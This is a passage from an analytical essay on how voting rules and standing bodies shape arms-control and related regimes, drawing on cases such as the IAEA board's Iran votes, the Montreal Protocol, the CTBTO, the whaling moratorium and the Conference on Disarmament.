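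The same veto therefore stalls a new limit, which benefits the state at 95, and entrenches an old one, which benefits the state at 40. A unanimity rule may look useless while members are trying to write a strict limit and very valuable once they have one. States can also find it harder to agree on a limit that will be hard to change. The state at 95 has more reason to hold out before signing a strict cap if it expects the cap to last indefinitely than if it could reopen the question in five years.

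### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory in *Veto Players* (2002), which compares national political systems. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. In general, the more veto players there are and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept.

But the preferences of a consensus body's members can matter more than their number. An extra veto player changes what the body can agree on only if its preference lies outside the range of the existing members' preferences. Suppose a sixth state that prefers 65 joins the five with a veto. Nothing changes, because any proposal that the states at 40 and 95 both accept is also acceptable to a state between them. If the newcomer prefers 98 instead, the strictest cap that can replace the default of 100 rises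 from 90 to 96. Removing the state at 95 from the original five has a much larger effect, because the other four could then agree unanimously on 40.

The right to make proposals matters too. With a default of 100 and a four-vote rule, either a cap of 40 or a cap of 70 would pass. If allowed to make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the state at 40 would propose 40 and the state at 70 would propose 70. A chair or secretariat that writes the draft can therefore influence the result without a vote.

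The example makes several assumptions, most of which Tsebelis's basic model shares. The states have only one number to decide, and each knows what the others want. Their preferences do not change, and a state dislikes a cap that is 10 too strict exactly as much as one that is 10 too loose. States vote on the merits and then comply with the result. They cannot pay each other for votes or leave the body.

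A veto is less final if states can pay each other. Moving from 100 to 40 puts the outcome 50 points further from the preference of the state at 95, while the other four gain 60, 30, 20 and 0 points, a total of 110. If a point were worth the same amount of money to all five, the states that gain could compensate the loser and still be better off. Governments seldom pay cash for votes, but they do exchange concessions, as the members of the chemical weapons treaty did when they accepted most of Russia's own list of chemicals.

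Posner and Sykes take the idea further, showing that quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number they buy, could in theory combine efficiency with protection. A state that cared intensely about a proposal could outweigh several that hardly cared, but only at a steeply rising cost. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

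Allowing exit weakens the majority instead. If four states impose a cap of 40 and the fifth leaves, the cap binds only the four that wanted it. Founders of organisations seem to understand this. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that vetoes and exit clauses tend to substitute for each other in founding treaties. Both safeguards are more common where the founders are very unequal in power. The ABM Treaty gave each side both, so it was an exception to the pattern of substitution.

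### The IAEA board and Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors can make a serious finding against a state without the agreement of every great power. It has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, mostly states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. Each member has one vote, and the board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count.

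In practice, the IAEA board prefers not to vote. After inspectors began investigating undeclared nuclear work in Iran, the board passed a series of resolutions by consensus between 2003 and August 2005. Payton, a political scientist who studies voting rules, argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote" even when they aim for consensus. A government on the board that refuses a compromise knows that the majority can call a vote and win it. The Conference on Disarmament requires consensus, so a government there can refuse a compromise without being outvoted.

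The board gave up on consensus over Iran in September 2005. Its main votes since then are below.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| November 2009 | 25–3–6 | Criticised the secret construction of the Fordow enrichment plant |
| November 2011 | 32–2–1 | Expressed concern about possible weapons research |
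| September 2012 | 31–1–3 | Pressed Iran to cooperate with that inquiry |
| June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Called for access to two sites |
| June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Pressed Iran to explain uranium traces |
| November 2022 | 26–2–5 | Repeated the demand as a matter of urgency |
| June 2024 | 20–2–12 | Repeated its demands for cooperation |
| November 2024 | 19–3–12 | Ordered a comprehensive report |
| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in non-compliance again |
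| November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demanded information on uranium stocks |
| September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council again |

Iran often responded to these votes by cooperating less or by expanding its programme. After the 2006 vote it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Two days after the vote in November 2009 it announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and after the November vote that year it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow. But two months after the 2020 vote, it agreed to let inspectors into the two sites.

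The votes don't explain all of this. Iran had its own reasons for expanding enrichment, including the American withdrawal in 2018 from the deal that limited it. The events of 2025 are especially hard to interpret because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day after the board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States soon joined. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July, according to Tabnak's Persian text of an IAEA report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). By then the sites the inspectors wanted to visit had been attacked, so the board's resolution was probably not Iran's main grievance.

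The link was more direct that November. On 9 September 2025, Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The board passed a new resolution on 20 November, and Iran wrote to the agency the same day to say that the Cairo agreement was over.

In June 2026, the IAEA board passed another resolution demanding that Iran disclose its remaining enriched uranium and admit inspectors, as Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026) reported. Iran dismissed the resolution as politicised and provocative, according to the state broadcaster's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026).

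The board needed a separate resolution to report Iran to the Security Council for the breach found in 2025, and it passed one in September, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed it, and only Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said that his country would cooperate "only to the extent that circumstances and safety permit", according to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran's president later said that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

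The board can call on a state to correct a breach, cut off the agency's assistance and report the state to the Security Council, but it cannot impose economic sanctions. The board can report a state by simple majority, but sanctions then need the approval of the Security Council, where five states have vetoes. In February 2006 Russia and China voted with the majority on the board to report Iran. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and adopted a series of sanctions when it did not. In September 2026 Russia and China voted against the referral and issued a joint statement with Iran that it had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China were likely to block action in the Security Council.

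The board's votes in 2006 and 2026 passed under the same rule and by similar margins. The main difference was what two veto holders wanted. In Tsebelis's terms, the veto players for sanctions sit on the Security Council, and changing the board's rule would not remove them.

The majority rule still mattered, because under consensus Russia or China could have blocked every finding and demand since 2020. Instead the board put its judgment on record and kept asking for reports, from which governments learn what the inspectors can no longer see. Before the strikes in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent suitable for a bomb. On 13 November 2026 it reported that it could not verify the present stock. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the uranium to weapons, but it did not conclude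 that this had happened.

That report did not end the deadlock. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's session that month. They said that since February the agency had carried out on-site checks only at the Bushehr power plant. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had declared in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats against Iran had ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The board had made its finding by majority vote, but inspectors still needed Iran's permission to enter.

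### The chemical weapons council

The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Western and other states ten, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. No state has a permanent seat or a veto. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, decisions on substance need two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, and decisions on procedure need a simple majority of all members.

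Because the rule counts all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This matters in disputes between large powers, when many governments prefer not to take sides. In November 2016 the council condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria by 28 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions. If one supporter had abstained, the text would have failed with 27 votes in favour and 4 against.

The council passed another decision on Syria in July 2020, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions. It gave the Syrian government 90 days to declare the facilities behind attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017 and to resolve other gaps in its declaration. When Syria did not comply, the matter went to the conference of all members, where suspending Syria's rights required two thirds of those present and voting, not counting abstentions. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to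 hold office in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Russia opposed the suspension but could not veto it, because the members could impose this penalty within their own organisation without the Security Council.

The two ways of counting would have produced different results on Iran. A requirement for two thirds of all IAEA board members would have meant 24 votes. The 2005 finding would have fallen short, as would every vote in the table since June 2024. The referral of September 2026 would have missed by one vote, although 88 per cent of the governments that voted for or against it were in favour. This comparison is only approximate, because some abstaining governments might have voted differently if their abstentions could have defeated the text. Still, a rule that requires "two thirds" without specifying whether that means all members or only those voting for or against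 leaves open how easily the body can act.

### Do majority rules produce more decisions?

The Iran and Syria cases involve only two bodies and a few unusual disputes. Statistical studies cover many more organisations, though few of those organisations deal with weapons. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. According to Forethought's summary of that research, about 45 per cent of such organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Smaller organisations were more likely to require unanimity.

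Political scientists have also tested whether the voting rule affects output. They took a random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, counted the decisions of each one's main body from 1980 to 2011, and compared each year's output with the organisation's average in all earlier years. Output was higher in the long run where members had given up more of their vetoes. Moving from the sample's lower quartile to its upper quartile on a scale of majority voting, from 0.12 to 0.37, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the output index. The index is logarithmic, so this does not mean 14 per cent more decisions. After the EU expanded majority voting in 2009, its score rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, or about 120 decisions. The model had predicted a rise of 0.05.

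The effect is modest and depends on some choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant without an adjustment for events affecting all organisations in a given year. Organisations that already voted by majority produced more decisions soon after extending the practice, but those that still worked mostly by consensus produced fewer at first after moving towards majority voting.

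Counting decisions can also mislead in arms control, because a resolution that repeats last year's demand counts as much as one that gets inspectors into a building. By this measure, the IAEA board would have done well on Iran in 2024 and 2025, when it voted more often than it had for years but got very little from Tehran.

In a survey that Forethought summarises, people who work in international organisations rated them as worse at solving problems where the rules required consensus. They gave better ratings where diplomats had a habit of real deliberation and where the secretariat was autonomous. Gould (2016) nevertheless found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus after coding the decision rules of 219 organisations. She regards this as a move towards greater opacity. When members settle everything before the meeting, outsiders cannot see who gave way or why.

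Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, doubts that formal rules are the main reason organisations perform well or badly. He argues that the chief obstacle is governments using organisations to promote their own narrow interests, and that organisations do better when they can make policy with some independence from governments. The study of 30 organisations, however, found that giving international officials more formal authority went with lower output in the short term. Both findings can hold, because Lall is concerned with how well an organisation performs, and officials can improve inspections or technical advice without member states passing more resolutions.

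Koremenos's point about commissions also applies to all these comparisons, because states choose the voting rules they expect to suit them. Governments that trust each other can accept majority voting, while rivals negotiating about weapons are more likely to insist on a veto. Part of the apparent benefit of majority voting may therefore come from having members who agree. The study of 30 organisations compared each organisation with its own past, which removes the effect of constant differences between them. However, this method cannot rule out that members adopted majority voting just as they were becoming more willing to cooperate.

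Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members is related to the design of general-purpose organisations but not of those with a specific task, perhaps because a narrow mandate gives the two kinds of government less to disagree about. An arms control body would usually have a specific task. Its founders may still demand vetoes, but more likely because of what they stand to lose in that field than because of how they govern at home.

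## When have standing bodies entrenched a regime?

The end of the ABM Treaty showed that a rule can be hard to amend but easy to abandon. For a regime to become entrenched, something must also deter members from leaving or cheating, or keep the rules useful enough that members want to stay.

A standing body can help in four ways:

- Its staff and data systems give members information that each would otherwise have to collect alone.
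- Its rules and funds create constituencies, such as companies or government offices, that benefit from the regime and defend it at home.
- An easy procedure for tightening the rules stops them from going out of date.
- A default that favours the existing rule lets supporters win by waiting, while opponents have to assemble a majority.

The international regimes on ozone, nuclear tests and whaling relied on standing bodies to very different degrees. The ozone and whaling regimes don't concern weapons, but they have operated for decades under voting rules that few arms control treaties have used.

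### How the ozone limits became stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. The modest first limits required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries had ten extra years.

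Under the 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the last of these cuts would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that regretted the cut would have had to persuade most of the others to cancel it, whereas in a consensus body it could have stopped a new proposal by withholding its consent.

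But the parties soon made the limits stricter. One of their two procedures for doing this is an adjustment, which changes the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt it. At first this majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, but a 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing and other countries. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

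To add a new chemical or a new kind of obligation, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

In September 1997, a meeting in Montreal adopted adjustments and an amendment together. The adjustments took effect on 5 June 1998, according to the UN's *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997). The amendment did not come into force until November 1999, and the United States ratified it only in 2003.

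The table lists the main changes, with phase-out dates for developed countries unless noted. HCFCs and HFCs are families of chemicals that industry used as substitutes for CFCs. HCFCs damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and HFCs hardly damage it at all but warm the climate.

| Year | Changed by adjustment | In force | Added by amendment | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | CFCs: full phase-out by 2000 instead of a 50% cut | March 1991 | Two solvents; a fund for developing countries | August 1992 |
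| 1992 | CFC phase-out moved from 2000 to 1996 | September 1993 | HCFCs; methyl bromide, a pesticide | June 1994 |
| 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs; methyl bromide phase-out by 2010 | August 1996 | None | |
| 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out moved from 2010 to 2005 | June 1998 | Licences for trade in the chemicals | November 1999 |
| 2007 | Developing countries' HCFC phase-out moved from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing | May 2008 | None | |
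| 2016 | None | | HFCs, with cuts of 80–85% by 2047 | January 2019 |

Some adjustments were so small that few governments would have started a new round of ratifications for them. In 1995, for example, the parties replaced the figure 3.1 with 2.8 in the formula that caps HCFCs, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records.

The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, without needing the two-thirds vote. But a reluctant government knew that the others could outvote it, as on the IAEA board.

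### How much was the procedure worth?

Governments had unusually good reasons to tighten these limits, whatever the procedure. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the expected harm included skin cancer in the rich countries that used most of the CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Large chemical companies could expect to sell the substitutes. Electronics firms, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found they could often clean them with water or skip the cleaning.

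A UN handbook (2018) divides the credit among governments, scientists, industry and civil society, and says that the ozone layer should recover by around the middle of the century. Sharing the credit is fair but doesn't separate the causes. Comparing the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol gives some idea of how much the procedure contributed.

Farmers used methyl bromide to clear soil of pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and many had no substitute that worked as well. In 1997 the parties tightened its limits by the same adjustment procedure they used for CFCs, but they also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. In 2005, when the phase-out was supposed to be complete, the United States had permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount. The exemptions shrank over the next decade as farmers found alternatives. The easy procedure let the parties set a strict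 deadline, but it could not make governments give up a chemical their farmers still wanted.

Large manufacturers were by then willing to accept limits on HFCs, but HFCs were not on the protocol's list, so the parties needed an amendment. Governments first proposed one in 2009 but did not adopt one until 2016, and it took effect in 2019. The 2007 HCFC adjustment, by contrast, took effect eight months after the parties agreed on it. The slow procedure explains only part of the delay, because India, China and others objected for years to handling a climate problem in an ozone treaty. They could have resisted an adjustment too, but two thirds of the parties might then have overruled them.

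Governments wanted stricter limits mostly because of the substitutes. Once they had agreed, the procedure made the limits binding on every party within months. Without it, each new limit would have bound some countries years before others, and manufacturers could have moved production to the countries that ratified last.

The Montreal Protocol also created its own supporters. The fund that the parties set up in 1990 pays developing countries for the extra cost of switching chemicals and helps pay for small ozone offices in more than 140 governments. The officials in those offices have a professional interest in the protocol. Companies that had invested in substitutes did not want competitors to go back to cheap CFCs. The protocol restricted trade in controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive.

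### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The nuclear test ban has had almost none of these advantages. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

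In November 1996, the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty created a Preparatory Commission, usually known as the CTBTO, to build the verification system before the treaty entered into force. The commission was to exist until the treaty's members had held their first conference. They can't hold it until the treaty is in force, so the commission remains in existence while the deadlock continues.

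The finished network is to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, according to the CTBTO (2025). The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The commission certified the first facilities in 2000 and the 300th in 2019, according to the conference abstract *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. The remaining sites are the most difficult, both politically and practically, and progress has slowed. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* later put the total at 307.

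The CTBTO's monitoring network works better than its designers expected. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in autumn 2026 that they had aimed to detect an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. The network can now detect 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It picked up all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared, according to a CTBTO statement (2026).

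Russia's conduct since 2023 suggests that governments are more committed to the network than to the treaty. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. A month later it completed the last of the 32 facilities on its territory. Floyd said in the same interview that Russia still runs them and sends their data to Vienna, where the commission shares it with all 188 signatories.

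This evidence is good but not conclusive, because Russia has not yet had to choose between the monitoring network and something it badly wanted. Russia remains a signatory, and the United States already took part in the monitoring without ratifying, so Russia could match the US position without leaving the network. By continuing to take part, it keeps its access to the data and its place in the commission, and gives up little.

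The network's role in largely ending nuclear testing is also doubtful. Floyd counts more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). But the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, four years before the commission certified its first station. The network therefore cannot have caused the halt, though it may have helped it last by assuring governments that they would notice if a rival tested a weapon of any size.

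*Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that signing the treaty also obliges a state not to defeat its purpose, even before it enters into force. The five permanent members of the Security Council said in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose.

In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first. Early in 2026 American officials accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. The CTBTO (2026) replied that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events near there on 22 June 2020, 12 seconds apart. Both were well below the size at which the network can recognise a nuclear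 test.

More than nine tenths of the commission's monitoring network is running, but the current accusations concern explosions too small for the network to identify. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the available seismic data inconclusive and wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. If the treaty were in force, its members could send inspectors to a suspected test site at short notice. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in autumn 2026, but the commission has no power to carry out a real one.

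Another weakness is that the commission depends on yearly contributions from governments, and some governments are behind on their payments. Its budget does not rise with inflation, and the European Union has said it is worried about this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). Stations wear out, so governments could weaken the network by underfunding it, without voting to close any stations.

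### The whaling moratorium

Whaling is the clearest case of a default entrenching a rule. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), created by a 1946 convention, keeps its catch limits in a technical annex called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting for or against. A change does not bind a member that objects to it within 90 days.

For its first quarter-century the commission mostly entrenched bad rules. It set a single Antarctic limit in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers could fill the quota with whatever they found, including the rarest species. Members that hunted whales could object to lower limits, and the prospect of objections helped keep the limits high. The commission did not abandon the unit until 1972.

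Many countries with no whaling industry then joined. On 23 July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. The moratorium received 78 per cent of the votes for and against, and would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

The members also promised to review the decision by 1990, but the zero limits had no end date, so they would continue if the review led to no change. In 1994 the commission accepted a scientific method for calculating how many whales its members could safely catch, but it has never used the method to set commercial limits. In 2006 supporters of whaling won a vote, by 33 to 32, on a declaration that the 1982 moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration did not lift the moratorium, because that would have taken 49 of the 65 votes.

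The moratorium never stopped all commercial whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to it, and Norway still hunts under its objection. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, and then hunted under a clause that lets governments issue research permits. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium.

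In 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow commercial catches of the more abundant whale species. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27, and in December Japan announced that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japanese ships resumed commercial whaling the next day. They now hunt only in Japan's own waters. Japan's exit weakened the commission's authority, but it also ended Japan's research hunts in the Antarctic, which many other members had objected to most.

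The right to object probably helped the moratorium survive. If the decision had bound every member, the whaling countries might all have left in the 1980s. Instead, most of them stayed in the commission for decades, but it had to let some of them ignore its most important rule.

The moratorium survived another challenge in autumn 2026. At a meeting in Hobart, Australia, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a path back to commercial whaling, but the proposal was withdrawn on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). A proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed again at the same meeting. Creating a sanctuary, like lifting the moratorium, takes three quarters of the votes, so the rule that protects the moratorium also makes it hard for conservationists to add further protections.

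A default like this gives opponents a reason to recruit allies. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially, and its critics attribute its support for whaling to Japanese money. Asked about this in 2024, its commissioner mentioned more than $200 million of Japanese support over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?", according to *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* by OceanCare, which campaigns against whaling. Both sides have recruited countries with little direct interest in the subject, but supporters of whaling have never reached the three-quarters majority needed to lift the moratorium.

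The commission is not the only reason whaling has declined, since fewer people now want to buy the meat. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because they were not profitable enough, and resumed in June 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026) reported. The government was planning to ask parliament to ban whaling altogether, which the commission could not do.

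People still disagree about whether the moratorium is a good rule. The International Whaling Commission adopted it when many whale populations had collapsed. Some species are now abundant, and Japan and Norway say a limited hunt would do no harm. Opponents of whaling answer that the industry has a long record of exceeding safe limits, or that killing whales is cruel whatever their numbers. The three-quarters rule makes the moratorium equally hard to lift whichever side is right.

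### Does survival count as success?

All three bodies still exist, whereas 218 (39 per cent) of the 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them had lasted less than ten. The figures cover organisations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat, so they leave out two-country bodies such as the SCC.

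Organisations with global membership and those with technical or scientific work were the most likely to survive. Security organisations seem to have been the most likely to end, usually during large political upheavals, and governments tended not to replace them. The finding about security organisations is less certain, because it is statistically significant only if an organisation with a successor counts as having survived. An arms control body could fit either pattern, since it does technical work for a security purpose.

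An organisation can end without having failed. Of the 218 that ended, 101 merged with another organisation or had a successor, and much of their work continued. A permanent organisation would replace the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission if the treaty came into force, and the Commission's members would count that as a success.

Survival also does not show that an organisation is achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as dead if the standard yearbook did not list it or called it inactive, and as a zombie if it still operated but its members traded less with each other than their size, distance and other circumstances would predict. About 52 per cent were alive and working, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead. By this measure, more than four in ten of the surviving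 organisations were not doing what their members founded them to do.

Trade depends on much besides the organisation, so some of the organisations Gray classes as zombies may have competent staff in a region at war, and some she classes as alive may owe their trade to growing economies. The proportions may also be different for arms control, where an inspectorate can be doing its job when it finds nothing. Gray's explanation applies more easily to arms control. She argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and let them act with some independence from governments. The secretariat of the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, had trouble filling its senior posts as its host city, Georgetown in Guyana, became poorer and more dangerous.

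In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray added a category for organisations that change. The whaling commission is one of these. It began as a body for managing whaling and now spends much of its effort on strandings, accidental capture in fishing nets and collisions with ships. The British government reports in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* that one of the commission's committees has recently doubled its active conservation plans to ten. The commission has done almost nothing on commercial whaling since the 1980s, measured by the catch limits it has set. Members that joined to stop whaling wanted this result, while Japan saw it as the failure of an organisation whose founding convention refers to developing the whaling industry.

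A regime's effect on how governments behave, especially when they have to give something up to comply, is a better measure than its survival. The ozone protocol does well by this measure because every party accepted limits that became much stricter after it joined, although cheap substitutes kept the cost down. The whaling moratorium has a mixed record. It held against a majority of voting members in 2006, but it did not stop the countries that most wanted to hunt. Russia has kept cooperating with the test ban network through a serious breakdown in relations with the West. However, if the United States or Russia decides that it needs to test, the network can do no more than make the test public.

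## When have standing bodies stalled new rules?

Opponents of the whaling moratorium have to win votes, but a government that opposes a new disarmament rule usually only has to keep the talks from finishing. It doesn't have to argue against the rule or even admit its opposition.

### How delegations hold up talks

A delegation's first chance to stall a conference is the adoption of the agenda, before talks begin. If this requires consensus, any delegation can prevent the meeting from formally starting. At the 2005 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members spent more than half of their four weeks arguing over the agenda and the timetable. Disputes about the rules of procedure, such as who may speak and when, also use up time.

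Once the agenda is settled, a government can refuse talks on one subject unless other governments accept talks on a second, which some of them do not want. Each side can then accuse the other of blocking.

Much of the remaining argument is over whether to say that diplomats will "negotiate" a subject, which commits them to producing an agreed text, or only "discuss", "consider" or "deal with" it, which does not. In 2000 Celso Amorim, then Brazil's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, proposed that its members negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons but only "deal with" nuclear disarmament and weapons in space. Even this proposal did not win consensus.

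When a mandate for discussion runs out, a reluctant government can offer to renew it instead of agreeing to a mandate for negotiation. The other members usually accept because refusing would end the talks, and they face the same choice when the new mandate expires.

Outsiders cannot easily tell these tactics from honest objections. A government may really care about who speaks, or think that two subjects belong together. It is more likely to be stalling if it keeps objecting after other governments have met its objections.

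### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament has had the same 65 members since 1999. They include all nine states with nuclear weapons, so a treaty they all accepted would be very valuable.

Its consensus rule covers procedure as well as treaties. At the start of each annual session, members must adopt an agenda and then a programme of work, which sets out the subjects they will negotiate and the committees that will negotiate them. Without a programme, they can still meet and make speeches. Because committees lapse at the end of the session, a government that allows a negotiation to start one year can stop it from resuming the next.

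Even the 1996 nuclear test ban did not get the consensus it needed in the Conference. India objected to the final text that August, partly because the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The vote got around India's veto in Geneva, but India can still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

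A ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons, was meant to come next. In 1995 the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, persuaded the members of the Conference on Disarmament to agree on a negotiating mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. They set up a committee in August 1998, which met for a few weeks, but in 1999 they could not agree to continue it. China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the United States would not negotiate on them. In 2004 the Bush administration also objected that nobody could effectively verify a fissile material treaty.

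In May 2009 the members adopted their first programme of work in more than ten years, and it included the fissile material negotiations. Pakistan joined the consensus but then would not agree to the practical arrangements, including the timetable, and the session ended before any negotiations began. Pakistan has argued ever since that a ban covering only future production would lock in India's advantage in existing material.

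Pakistan's objection concerns its security, and a different voting rule would not remove it. If the other members outvoted Pakistan, it could decline to sign. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have said they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, so a treaty without Pakistan, India and China would mostly bind governments that have already stopped. This is probably why supporters of a treaty have not negotiated one elsewhere. They did use majority votes in the General Assembly to set up two expert groups on the subject in the 2010s.

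When the Conference's rotating presidency came to Pakistan in August 2026, the deadlock was thirty years old.

### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, has 128 member states and no permanent council. But its members meet every year, and since 2014 they have repeatedly renewed the mandate for talks on autonomous weapons, so these talks have worked much like a standing body.

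Autonomous weapons reached the UN as a subject in 2013, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said on the podcast Global Dispatches. A UN human rights investigator warned that weapons able to choose their own targets might violate the laws of war, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the question the next year. The convention was a reasonable place for it because its members had already agreed by consensus on a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and on rules for clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

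After early informal meetings, a formal group of governmental experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. At the December 2021 review conference, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the members agreed "merely to continue discussions", according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

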